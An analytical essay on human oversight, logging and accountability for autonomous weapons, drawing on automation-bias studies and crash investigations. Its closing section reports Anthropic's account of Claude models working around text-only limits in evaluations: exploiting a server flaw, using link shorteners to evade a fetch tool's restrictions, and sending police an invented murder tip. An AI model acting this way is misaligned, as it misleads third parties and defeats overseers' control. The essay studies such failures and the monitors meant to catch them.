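The aid still improved overall performance. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives averages of 88.7 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without. Students with the aid got about eleven more of the 88 ordinary events right and about six fewer of the 12 on which it failed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the errors are. Eleven faster responses to gulls would not justify six extra errors by the harbour operator if one of them was a shot at the ferry.

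The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. A warning that the system is imperfect may therefore do little good, because people can believe the warning and still not check.

Professional pilots made similar errors. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning in simulated flights, though they said afterwards that such a warning wasn't enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

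Reliance also varies with how much people know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. For each of ten aircraft, volunteers made an identification, usually received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. With AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn favour the explanation that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

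Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though. In practice rounds without a time limit, the volunteers averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of those rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds where the advice was right. Using a statistical model, they estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

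Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it. The cadets already did better in practice, with 77% correct against 52%, although the model adjusts for this. They also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they interpret as a sign of "algorithm aversion", an unjustified distrust of machines. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they counted is almost exactly what it would be if they had included every easier round with AI advice. If they did, many of the apparent rejections came from people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

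Even the reassuring 8.3% may not apply to a gun crew. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while a supervisor usually sees the machine's output first, as the students in the 1999 experiment did. The test also didn't measure errors of omission, which matter a great deal when the gun will fire unless somebody notices a problem.

### The Tempe crash

Supervisors also stop watching. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The American transport-safety investigator NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

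| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors detected the woman, but the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification kept changing, and with each change the software discarded her earlier movements |
| 1.2 s | The software recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounded as the car planned to slow gradually |
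| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer |

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 miles an hour, so the alarm came about two seconds too late to prevent the crash, however quickly the operator reacted.

An attentive operator wouldn't have needed the alarm. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. The actual operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. One of those glances, earlier in the trip on the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds.

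The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for not guarding against complacency, which it considered typical of people supervising automation. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so an operator had little reason to expect trouble on a given trip. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars, and supervisors rarely watched the video of the remaining one. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

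After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's braking system switched on. Based on Volvo's simulations, that system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Keeping it on is probably the most valuable of the three changes, because it works even if nobody is looking.

### The disputed reports about Lavender

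In Tempe, the car's speed set the time available. An organisation can create the same shortage by giving people too many cases to check.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that Israel's army had used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The human check on Lavender is a form of prior approval, because the system doesn't fire weapons itself. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. According to Fortune (2024), the sources also said that Lavender's list had reached 37,000 people and that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. Fortune couldn't verify the claims, which came from unnamed intelligence officers.

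If those figures were right, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. Checking each person's sex would have caught only the women among them. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in 26 eight-hour days.

Israel's army, the IDF, rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the civilian harm expected from each strike.

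The army and the sources contradict each other on what the software does. Both could be right about the length of the checks, because the army described what its rules require and the sources described what officers did. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They also think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. Records of how long officers spent on each target could settle the question, but Israel hasn't published any.

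RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that any hurried review probably came from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. The last two have to do with how an army organises the work, and other armies face them too. Kahn and colleagues describe an American targeting system, Maven, with which 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. US forces reportedly relied on it in 2026 to strike thousands of targets in Iran. Somebody should measure how long the checks take when output per person rises a hundredfold, although the rise alone doesn't prove that anybody skipped one.

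### Which remedies work

Teaching people about automation bias can make them less likely to follow false instructions. Skitka describes a second experiment, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs with the same imperfect aid. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six false instructions. Those told they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, and those taught about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59. Only the last group did clearly better, and it still followed 43% of the false instructions. The training made no difference to how many unannounced events the students missed.

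In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and found that complacency affected experts as well as beginners and that simple practice didn't overcome it.

They also found that complacency occurs when other manual tasks compete for the operator's attention, which is an argument for limiting workload. The harbour operator, for example, shouldn't also answer the radio. Time also limits how many drones one person can handle. If each decision takes seven seconds, an operator with 37 seconds can judge five slow drones, so the navy needs a second operator or a rule set in advance for the sixth.

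However, the second operator must have a real share of the job. In Skitka's experiment, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. The second student also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, so the result may not apply to a partner who only monitors. The NTSB thought that removing Uber's second operator had made testing less safe, but it had no comparison of crashes in testing with one operator and with two.

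Displays that only remind people to check seem useless. In the same experiment, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs get people to verify the machine's output for themselves. Poor explanations can increase misplaced trust. At the harbour, the screen could show the camera picture and the measured wingspan first, and reveal the software's label only after the operator has made a guess. This would follow the order of the West Point test and add a second or two.

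Evidence that making people justify their decisions helps is weak. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, but those pilots didn't perform significantly better. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared, so a justification written afterwards can be sincere but wrong. Requiring a written reason before approval makes more sense for a list of targets than for a gun, because no one can write a reason in 3.5 seconds.

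Drills with planted errors have a better rationale. According to the NTSB, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Planting false targets would let operators see failures more often. None of these studies tested such drills on weapon crews, so the benefit is a reasonable guess. But the drills would certainly show how often an operator misses planted errors. By the rule of three, an operator who catches 30 in a row probably misses fewer than 1 in 10. One who misses half has a veto in name only, and the navy should know that before a real attack. It would have to lock the gun during these drills so that a planted error couldn't cause a real shot.

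### When the person is wrong and the machine is right

More human control would not have saved the 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655, all of whom died when the American warship *Vincennes* shot it down in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

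A veto can also do harm by blocking correct shots. Let *a* be the share of wrong shots that the operator stops, and *b* the share of correct shots that the operator stops by mistake. As before, *p* is the probability that the target is hostile, *W* the cost of a wrong shot and *M* the cost of a missed drone. The veto is worth having when

(1 − *p*)*aW* > *pbM*

At the harbour, *W* = 99*M* and the gun fires without operator approval only when *p* is above 0.998. At exactly 0.998, the operator's power to stop shots does more good than harm only if *a*, the share of wrong shots stopped, is more than about five times *b*, the share of correct shots blocked. An operator who stops half the wrong shots can therefore block up to about a tenth of the correct ones before doing net harm. If *p* is 0.9999, an operator who blocks even 1% of correct shots does more harm than good, even if they stop every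 wrong one.

That calculation assumes the machine's probabilities are correct. If conditions have changed and the true *p* is only 0.9, the veto is worthwhile as long as *a* is more than about an eleventh of *b*, which even an unskilled operator could achieve. A veto is therefore most valuable in unfamiliar conditions, where confidence scores tend to be wrong, and least valuable on targets like those in the trials.

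The *Vincennes* crew overrode the machine to fire, and the harbour rules can make that harder than overriding it to hold fire. One operator should be able to stop the gun with a single switch. Before anyone fires at something the system identifies as a civil aircraft, a second person should have to examine the raw picture and reach the same conclusion as the first without having heard it.

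## What must be recorded, and who can be held to account?

Several members of the *Vincennes* crew told investigators that the airliner had been descending towards their ship, but the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing. Without that recording, the US Navy would have had only the crew's memories. A log doesn't protect the people in the aircraft, but it lets engineers find the fault and gives a court or a commander evidence about who should be held accountable.

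### What a useful log holds

An investigator should be able to use the harbour log to reconstruct what data the gun's software had, which rules were active, what the gun did and what the people in charge knew at the time. The sample entry below covers one shot. The object fell in the "ask" tier, so the gun waited for the operator.

| Field | Entry 48,213 |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 August, 09:42:07.3 UTC, clock error below 0.01 s |
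| Software | Fire control 4.2.1, classifier model 17 |
| Active limits | Use statement 7, active from 08:10 to 12:10, engagement 3 of 12 |
| Sensor data | Radar track 147: 1,320 m from the quay, 85 m high, approaching at 40 m/s. Links to the raw radar and camera files |
| Confidence | Hostile drone 0.94, gull 0.05, light aircraft 0.01 |
| Input checks | Radar and camera agree. No identification signal. Ferry at the pier according to both radar and broadcast |
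| Operator | Console 1, operator 22. Picture shown 09:41:52.3, shot approved 09:42:05.1 |
| Authority | Order 118, signed by the duty officer |
| Action | Fired a burst of 20 rounds |
| Link to entry 48,212 | A short code computed from that entry |

The entry must include the raw files because a processed track can hide the error investigators are looking for. If the software mislabels a light aircraft as a drone, the track will repeat the label, while the camera picture may show a cockpit. The entry must also include the model version because engineers can rerun the decision only on the same software.

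Clocks have to agree across the system. If the radar's clock is half a second ahead of the gun's, the log will misplace a slow drone by 20 metres and a fast one by 150. The log could also put events in the wrong order, showing that an operator pressed stop after the burst when they had pressed it before. Many systems get the time from satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can spoof, so the base should have its own clock to check them against.

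The operator's times may be the most revealing part of the log. Operator 22 had the picture for 12.8 seconds before approving the shot. If the log showed approvals after 0.4 seconds all month, the navy would know that approval had become a formality.

### Protecting the record

The people with the best access to a log are often those whose conduct it covers. A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash function *H* turns any file into a short code, called a digest, and the slightest change to the file produces a completely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest under a modern hash function. The recorder computes each new digest from the new entry and the digest before it:

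*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If somebody changes the confidence score in entry 41 from 0.94 to 0.999, the digest of entry 41 no longer matches, and neither does any later digest, because each depends on the one before. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every digest from entry 41 to the end.

A laptop could do that in seconds, so a chain that exists only on the base offers little protection against someone who controls the recorder. Sending the latest digest elsewhere solves this. If headquarters receives one every minute, a forger can rewrite at most the last minute without creating a mismatch. A typical digest is 32 bytes, so sending one every minute adds up to about 46 kilobytes a day.

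A digital signature shows which recorder produced an entry, as long as the secret signing key stays inside the recorder. A thief who extracts the key could forge old entries as well as new ones. In the late 1990s the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a remedy in which the recorder computes a new key from the current one after each entry, then erases the old one. A thief who steals the current key can't work out the earlier keys, so can't forge the entries made with them.

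Neither method detects an entry that the recorder never wrote. Numbering the entries consecutively helps, as does writing a routine entry every second even when nothing happens, because any pause in recording is then visible. A hash chain also preserves entries whether or not their data is true.

How long to keep the data depends partly on its size. One camera recording 8 megabits a second fills 86 gigabytes a day. Written entries take much less space. If the system follows 200 objects a day for five minutes each, and writes a 500-byte entry for each object ten times a second, it produces 300 megabytes a day. A year of these entries takes little more space than one day of video. The navy could therefore keep all the text for years and delete ordinary video after 90 days. It should keep the video of every shot, veto and failed check indefinitely, because the statute of the International Criminal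 Court sets no time limit on prosecuting war crimes.

The crew should be able to add notes but not delete anything. The supplier needs the technical data to repair faults, but it shouldn't hold the only copy, since its own software may have caused them. Investigators need to read everything, and the log should record each time anyone opens it.

### When the weapon is destroyed or captured

A gun can keep its own log after firing, but a munition that dives into its target destroys any log it carries, so most of the record has to be stored elsewhere before impact. The launcher can store the software version, target profile, limits and authorising officer's name before launch. In flight, the munition can send short entries with its position, the scores for its chosen target and a small image. These use far less bandwidth than continuous video, although any transmission may help an enemy locate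 the munition.

Jamming can cut off the record just before an attack, when it matters most. Under the 20-second rule suggested earlier for the patrol drone, investigators would miss at most 20 seconds of its transmissions before an attack. A second aircraft filming from a distance could record part of that gap. A munition that searches for targets for an hour without a link would leave no record of its choice of target unless its memory survived, which is a reason to be stricter about where the navy uses it.

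If the system is captured, its log can reveal too much. An enemy who read the harbour log would learn that the gun won't fire across the channel while the ferry is in it. Encryption can prevent this if the recorder holds a public key, which can only encrypt entries, and the key that decrypts them stays at headquarters. Once the recorder has encrypted an entry and erased the unencrypted copy, even the recorder can't read it.

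Encryption doesn't protect the limits completely, since the targeting software needs a readable copy to apply them. An enemy with enough time might extract that copy from a captured munition. Some designers will prefer a memory that erases itself on capture, but that would also destroy evidence of an unlawful attack. Erasure would be acceptable only for data the munition had already transmitted.

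### Recorders in aircraft, cars and robots

Airliners have carried recorders for decades. The flight data recorder keeps at least 25 hours of measurements such as height, speed and control positions, and a separate recorder captures cockpit sound. The memory units in both can survive an hour in a 1,100°C fire. Under the international convention on civil aviation, accident investigators use the recordings to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which makes crews more willing to accept being recorded.

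Even these recorders lose evidence if they store too little. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but its voice recorder kept running on the ground. It stored only two hours of audio, so it overwrote the event before anyone preserved the recording. A gun that stays switched on after a wrong shot could overwrite its records in the same way, so every shot should automatically lock the related files.

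Cars with automated lane keeping carry a simpler recorder under UN Regulation 157. It is mainly meant to show whether the driver or the system was in control. It stores events such as activation, deactivation, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision, usually with a reason. It also records the software version and the time to within a second. The limited content keeps the record inexpensive and makes it easy to compare between manufacturers. But the record doesn't include camera footage, and one-second timing can be too coarse. In the Tempe crash, one second separated the software's recognition of an emergency from its next action, and a drone covers 40 metres in that time.

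In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", which is closer to what the harbour needs. It would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could work out why the robot behaved as it did. They took the idea from aviation, where independent investigators read the recorder and publish what they find. Independent, public investigations are harder to copy for a weapon, because an air force can install a recorder in a year or two but may be unwilling to let outsiders read it.

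### Cruise's footage

Two American crashes show that an intact recording can still fail to reach the people who need it. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres).

The technical cause was fairly easy to find. According to Cruise, the engineering firm Exponent found that the car had classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

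Cruise handled disclosure to regulators much worse. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, and Cruise had a 45-second video of it. Staff planned to play the video in meetings with officials that day and let it "speak for itself", but connection problems probably disrupted playback in three of the meetings. A law firm's review, quoted by Michigan Public (2024), found that the employees "remained silent" about what the officials were likely to have missed.

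That afternoon Cruise sent the federal regulator, NHTSA, a written report that left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA a working copy of the video the same day, but didn't correct the report, even in a submission ten days after the crash. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

The sequence of events is clearer than whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But Cruise had hired the firm, and in November 2024 the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for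 the Northern District of California, sets out the terms, which include a $500,000 fine and three years in which prosecutors can revive the case if Cruise breaks the agreement. Although the admission was part of a bargain, it is stronger evidence about the written report than the firm's review.

NHTSA had the footage within a day, so a rule that only required Cruise to keep and hand over the recording would have changed little. Regulators also need a written account that covers everything the machine did, including what it did after the first impact. At the harbour, someone outside the gun's chain of command should compare that account with the log.

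### The data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

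After a crash, a Tesla normally packs its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued, and from May 2023 they asked Tesla for the crash data. Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla. Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that the car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy.

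Tesla explained that it had searched its index for the identification numbers of the car's computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had sent nothing. The plaintiffs alleged deliberate concealment and asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case, or at least its central issue, against Tesla without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) confirms that Tesla had the data all along. Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she did not find enough evidence of intent. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs it had caused. Electrek's description of a long deception therefore goes further than the court's findings.

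The later *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists as undisputed that the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but didn't warn McGee of them or apply its emergency brakes. A recorder that stored only who was in control would not have captured these facts.

Other facts counted against McGee, who had pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot's 45-mile-an-hour limit. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often responded by shifting into park and back into drive, then carrying on with Autopilot. Tesla had records of this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Misuse at the harbour could also go unchecked if nobody reads the log until after an accident. A monthly review would reveal an operator who approves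 everything immediately.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber has asked the appeals court to throw out the award.

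It is hard to say how much the missing data influenced the verdict. Tesla (2025) argued in its request for a new trial that the judge should have kept evidence about the data from the jury. It also pointed out that Bloom had found the handling of the data too weakly linked to the victims' injuries to support punitive damages. That finding seems right, since nothing Tesla did with the data after the crash could have caused the crash.

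Crash data can also clear a manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that when a Tesla hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, American investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot. In an earlier case, the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* used the car's data to show that Autopilot was on when a Tesla drove under a lorry in 2019.

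The plaintiffs succeeded because they could look for the data in a second place. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman describes a small memory card behind the dashboard that can hold data back to the day of purchase, in a proprietary format that is very hard to extract. He advises people to let nobody touch the computer after a serious crash. The experts recovered the Benavides data about five and a half years after the collision, so a one-year storage limit could have destroyed it. For the harbour, two organisations should each hold a copy in a documented format. Every few months, an inspector could pick an old shot at random and ask both to produce the record, which would expose a broken index before anyone needed the data.

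### Why the log may not explain the decision

About 1.65 seconds before the Key Largo collision, Autopilot aborted and showed a visual alert without giving a cause. Ordinary software can easily avoid this, because a program that stops when a sensor fails can also log "sensor failed".

A neural network has no such condition to record. It computes a score from the camera picture through many layers of arithmetic, using millions of numbers acquired in training. The recorder could save every intermediate result, but this would give an investigator a complete account of the calculation without a reason that a person could recognise. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI report (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), describes this as a problem for gathering evidence, because investigators may see the inputs and outputs but not how the system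 got from one to the other.

Engineers can still use the log to run experiments. Suppose the harbour classifier gives an electric aircraft a score of 0.97 for "drone". Engineers can load the same model version, feed it the same picture and hide one part at a time. If the score falls to 0.30 when they hide the propellers, the network was probably relying on them. The engineers can then test a hundred other pictures to see whether the pattern holds. This may be enough to correct the fault, but it doesn't prove that the propellers mattered for the reason the engineers have in mind. Hiding part of a picture also creates an image unlike those the network was trained on.

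To replay a decision exactly, the log has to include the software's memory at the moment of the decision if the software combines each picture with earlier ones. Replaying it on a different processor can also change how numbers are rounded, which hardly matters at 0.5 but could move a score across the 0.998 threshold.

The opacity of autonomous systems is a weaker argument for human gunners than it first appears. Gunners can say why they fired, but their explanations may be wrong, like those of the airline pilots who "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared. Nobody can put a gunner back in the same state of mind and change one detail of the scene, as investigators can with a replayable machine. Such a machine may be easier to study than a witness when a navy wants to prevent the next error, but it's a poor substitute when a court wants to know what someone intended.

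### From a cause to a responsible person

Suppose the gun shoots down a student pilot's aircraft during a war. Technical attribution traces the shot to a software version, an operator and an order. Legal responsibility depends on what the people involved knew and what they had a duty to do. The technical fault is the same in each case below, because the classifier mistook the aircraft for a drone, but different people may be legally responsible.

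| What the records show | Who may have to answer |
|---|---|
| The operator recognised a civilian pilot in the picture and approved the shot | The operator, possibly for a war crime |
| The duty officer knew about a training flight and activated the gun without keeping the route clear | The duty officer |
| The base commander allowed a retrained classifier into use without new trials | The commander, and those who ran the approval process |
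| Everybody followed the rules, and the aircraft was unlike any in the trials | Perhaps nobody personally |

Critics of autonomous weapons worry that the last row will become the usual case. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it could be unfair to blame anyone for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He reasoned that its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose wrongly, its commander couldn't predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch has similarly argued that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap.

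At UN talks on autonomous weapons, states agreed that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Bo and colleagues explain that a state is responsible for its agents' breaches of the law of war, whether or not a court convicts any of them. If the review process, the training and the orders were each slightly inadequate, the state may have broken its obligations even though nobody committed a crime. Some government representatives argue that autonomy makes responsibility easier to trace, because the weapon acts on conditions that its users set in advance.

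That reply works well for the harbour gun, because an officer switches it on for four hours under a written use statement, with a cap of twelve engagements, and the log contains the order. It works less well for a munition that searches a large area for days using a broad target profile, because the officer's order specifies little about any particular attack. Sparrow's argument therefore applies much more to some weapons than to others, and tight use limits narrow the responsibility gap.

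A gap remains in criminal law. According to Bo and colleagues, individuals could face prosecution if they use an autonomous weapon intending to attack civilians, or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough, and neglecting precautions is not in itself a war crime under international law. An officer who forgets to check for training flights may therefore have breached a duty without committing an international crime. The same is true of an officer who carelessly orders an artillery strike, so autonomy didn't create this problem. But autonomy may make the problem more common, because more people contribute to each shot and fewer of them choose the target.

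State responsibility also won't fully satisfy anyone who thinks an individual should be held to blame for a wrongful death, because a government can pay compensation from public funds while everyone involved keeps their job. Military discipline is an option between state compensation and criminal punishment. Bo and colleagues recommend routine administrative investigations, which can deal with poor training or a bad approval process that no criminal court would consider.

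For every kind of responsibility, they argue that a state must be able to identify a breach, examine how it happened and attribute it to someone. The gun's log covers only part of this. Investigators need the trial results to tell a breach from an accident, because those results show whether the failure was foreseeable. The manual and training records help show what the operator knew about the system's limits. A chart of who decides what, written before the weapon enters service, helps investigators link a failure to the person responsible for preventing it. Britain has called for an auditable record of who decided to field a system and why they thought it suitable.

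Bo and colleagues conclude that a weapon that prevented a state from tracing conduct in this way would probably be incompatible with the law of war, and that states shouldn't deploy it. They don't say how much a system may leave unexplained before that conclusion applies. A sensible minimum would be that investigators can establish which version fired, on what data, on whose order and within which limits, even if they can't explain the network's reasoning.

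Getting access to records is harder than making them. Outside investigators usually depend on the state to share its evidence, unless they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. The hash chain offers a modest improvement. A navy could deposit its daily digests with a neutral body, which would learn nothing about the gun from them. If the navy later released the log of a disputed shot, the neutral body could check whether anyone had altered it since the navy deposited that day's digest. The navy could still refuse to release the log.

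## How is a written rule made binding on the machine?

A log can provide proof that a shot broke a rule, but only after the gun has fired. To prevent such a shot, the navy has to build the rule into something that can stop the gun. The options range from a card on the operator's desk to a steel block on the gun mount.

### Five means of enforcement, weakest first

| Means | At the harbour | What defeats it | Who can remove it |
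|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the operator | A card forbids shots across the ferry channel | Haste, forgetfulness, a contrary order | The operator, at any moment |
| Instruction or training given to an AI | A prompt tells the software agent that lists expected flights to change nothing else | Misreading, a competing instruction in an email | Anyone who can edit the prompt or retrain the model |
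| Software permission | The agent's account has no right to change the gun's settings | A gap in the permission | The system administrator |
| Runtime monitor | A separate computer cuts the firing circuit unless every condition holds | False sensor data | Anyone who can change the monitor's software |
| Physical interlock | A steel stop keeps the barrel from turning towards the town | A spanner | A technician at the gun |

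Training can make a breach rare, but it can't rule one out. A permission doesn't depend on the model's understanding, so it works even if the model has misunderstood its instructions.

The stronger means of enforcement work for fewer kinds of rules. A steel stop can protect the town because the town doesn't move, but it can't adjust to the ferry's sailing times. The navy would therefore need a steel stop for the town, a software monitor for the ferry, and written orders for any rules that can't be built into either.

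The ranking also assumes the monitor is hard to change. If the supplier can rewrite it over the network, it is no stronger than a permission, and the same access might let the supplier switch the gun off.

### Instructions that Claude worked around

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published examples of models overstepping limits that existed mainly as text. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Models also used link shorteners to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

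Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in most cases a model that couldn't complete its task as given worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". The false tip came from an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip.

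The police later found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Most people would have understood that a false murder tip was not allowed, whatever the list said. A list of forbidden acts permits everything its writer didn't think of, so a list of permitted acts would have been safer. A summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks clearer statements of targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and on classifiers that monitor for bad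 behaviour.

A better-worded instruction would still have left the decision to the model. If the test browser had been unable to submit forms, the tip would not have been sent, however the model interpreted its instructions. The link-shortening cases suggest that even a limit built into software can be too narrow. The fetching tool presumably checked the address the model supplied, but not the page it led to.

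Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. This is close to a physical interlock, but it rules out any test that needs live access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a less drastic measure, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such an alert on 18 July would have made an 81-day delay much less likely, though a classifier can miss attempts.

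### DJI's no-fly zones become warnings

A company can also weaken a limit on purpose. A geofence is a boundary in a vehicle's software that the vehicle is prevented from crossing. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, introduced one in 2013 to keep its customers away from places such as airports and prisons. Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS*, a guide for pilots who use one mapping app, explains that any pilot with a verified account could remove the block in some zones, while pilots had to ask DJI for permission in restricted zones.

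On 13 January 2025, DJI (2025) changed its restricted zones in the United States to "Enhanced Warning Zones", as it had already done in much of Europe. The app now shows pilots an alert but lets them keep flying. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* lists nuclear power plants, airports and wildfires among the places where the block ended. Pilots got the change by clicking "Update" in the app.

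DJI argued that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for each flight, and that in more than a decade the regulators had never made geofencing compulsory. They had chosen other measures, such as requiring drones to broadcast an identity, like a number plate. DJI also said that its old zones didn't always match the official American maps, and that pilots with instant official approval to fly near an airport still had to wait for DJI to review their applications by hand. Some of those pilots worked for emergency services.

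Critics replied that a warning doesn't stop anyone. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) pointed out that pilots can bypass it, and that an unauthorised DJI drone had just hit a firefighting aircraft. The authorities were still looking for the operator when DJI announced the change, according to EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes “Geo-Fencing” From DJI Drones In The U.S*. The collision happened while the old system was still in force, so it is weaker evidence than it looks, but it does show that some pilots fly where they mustn't. DJI said there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but gave no incident figures.

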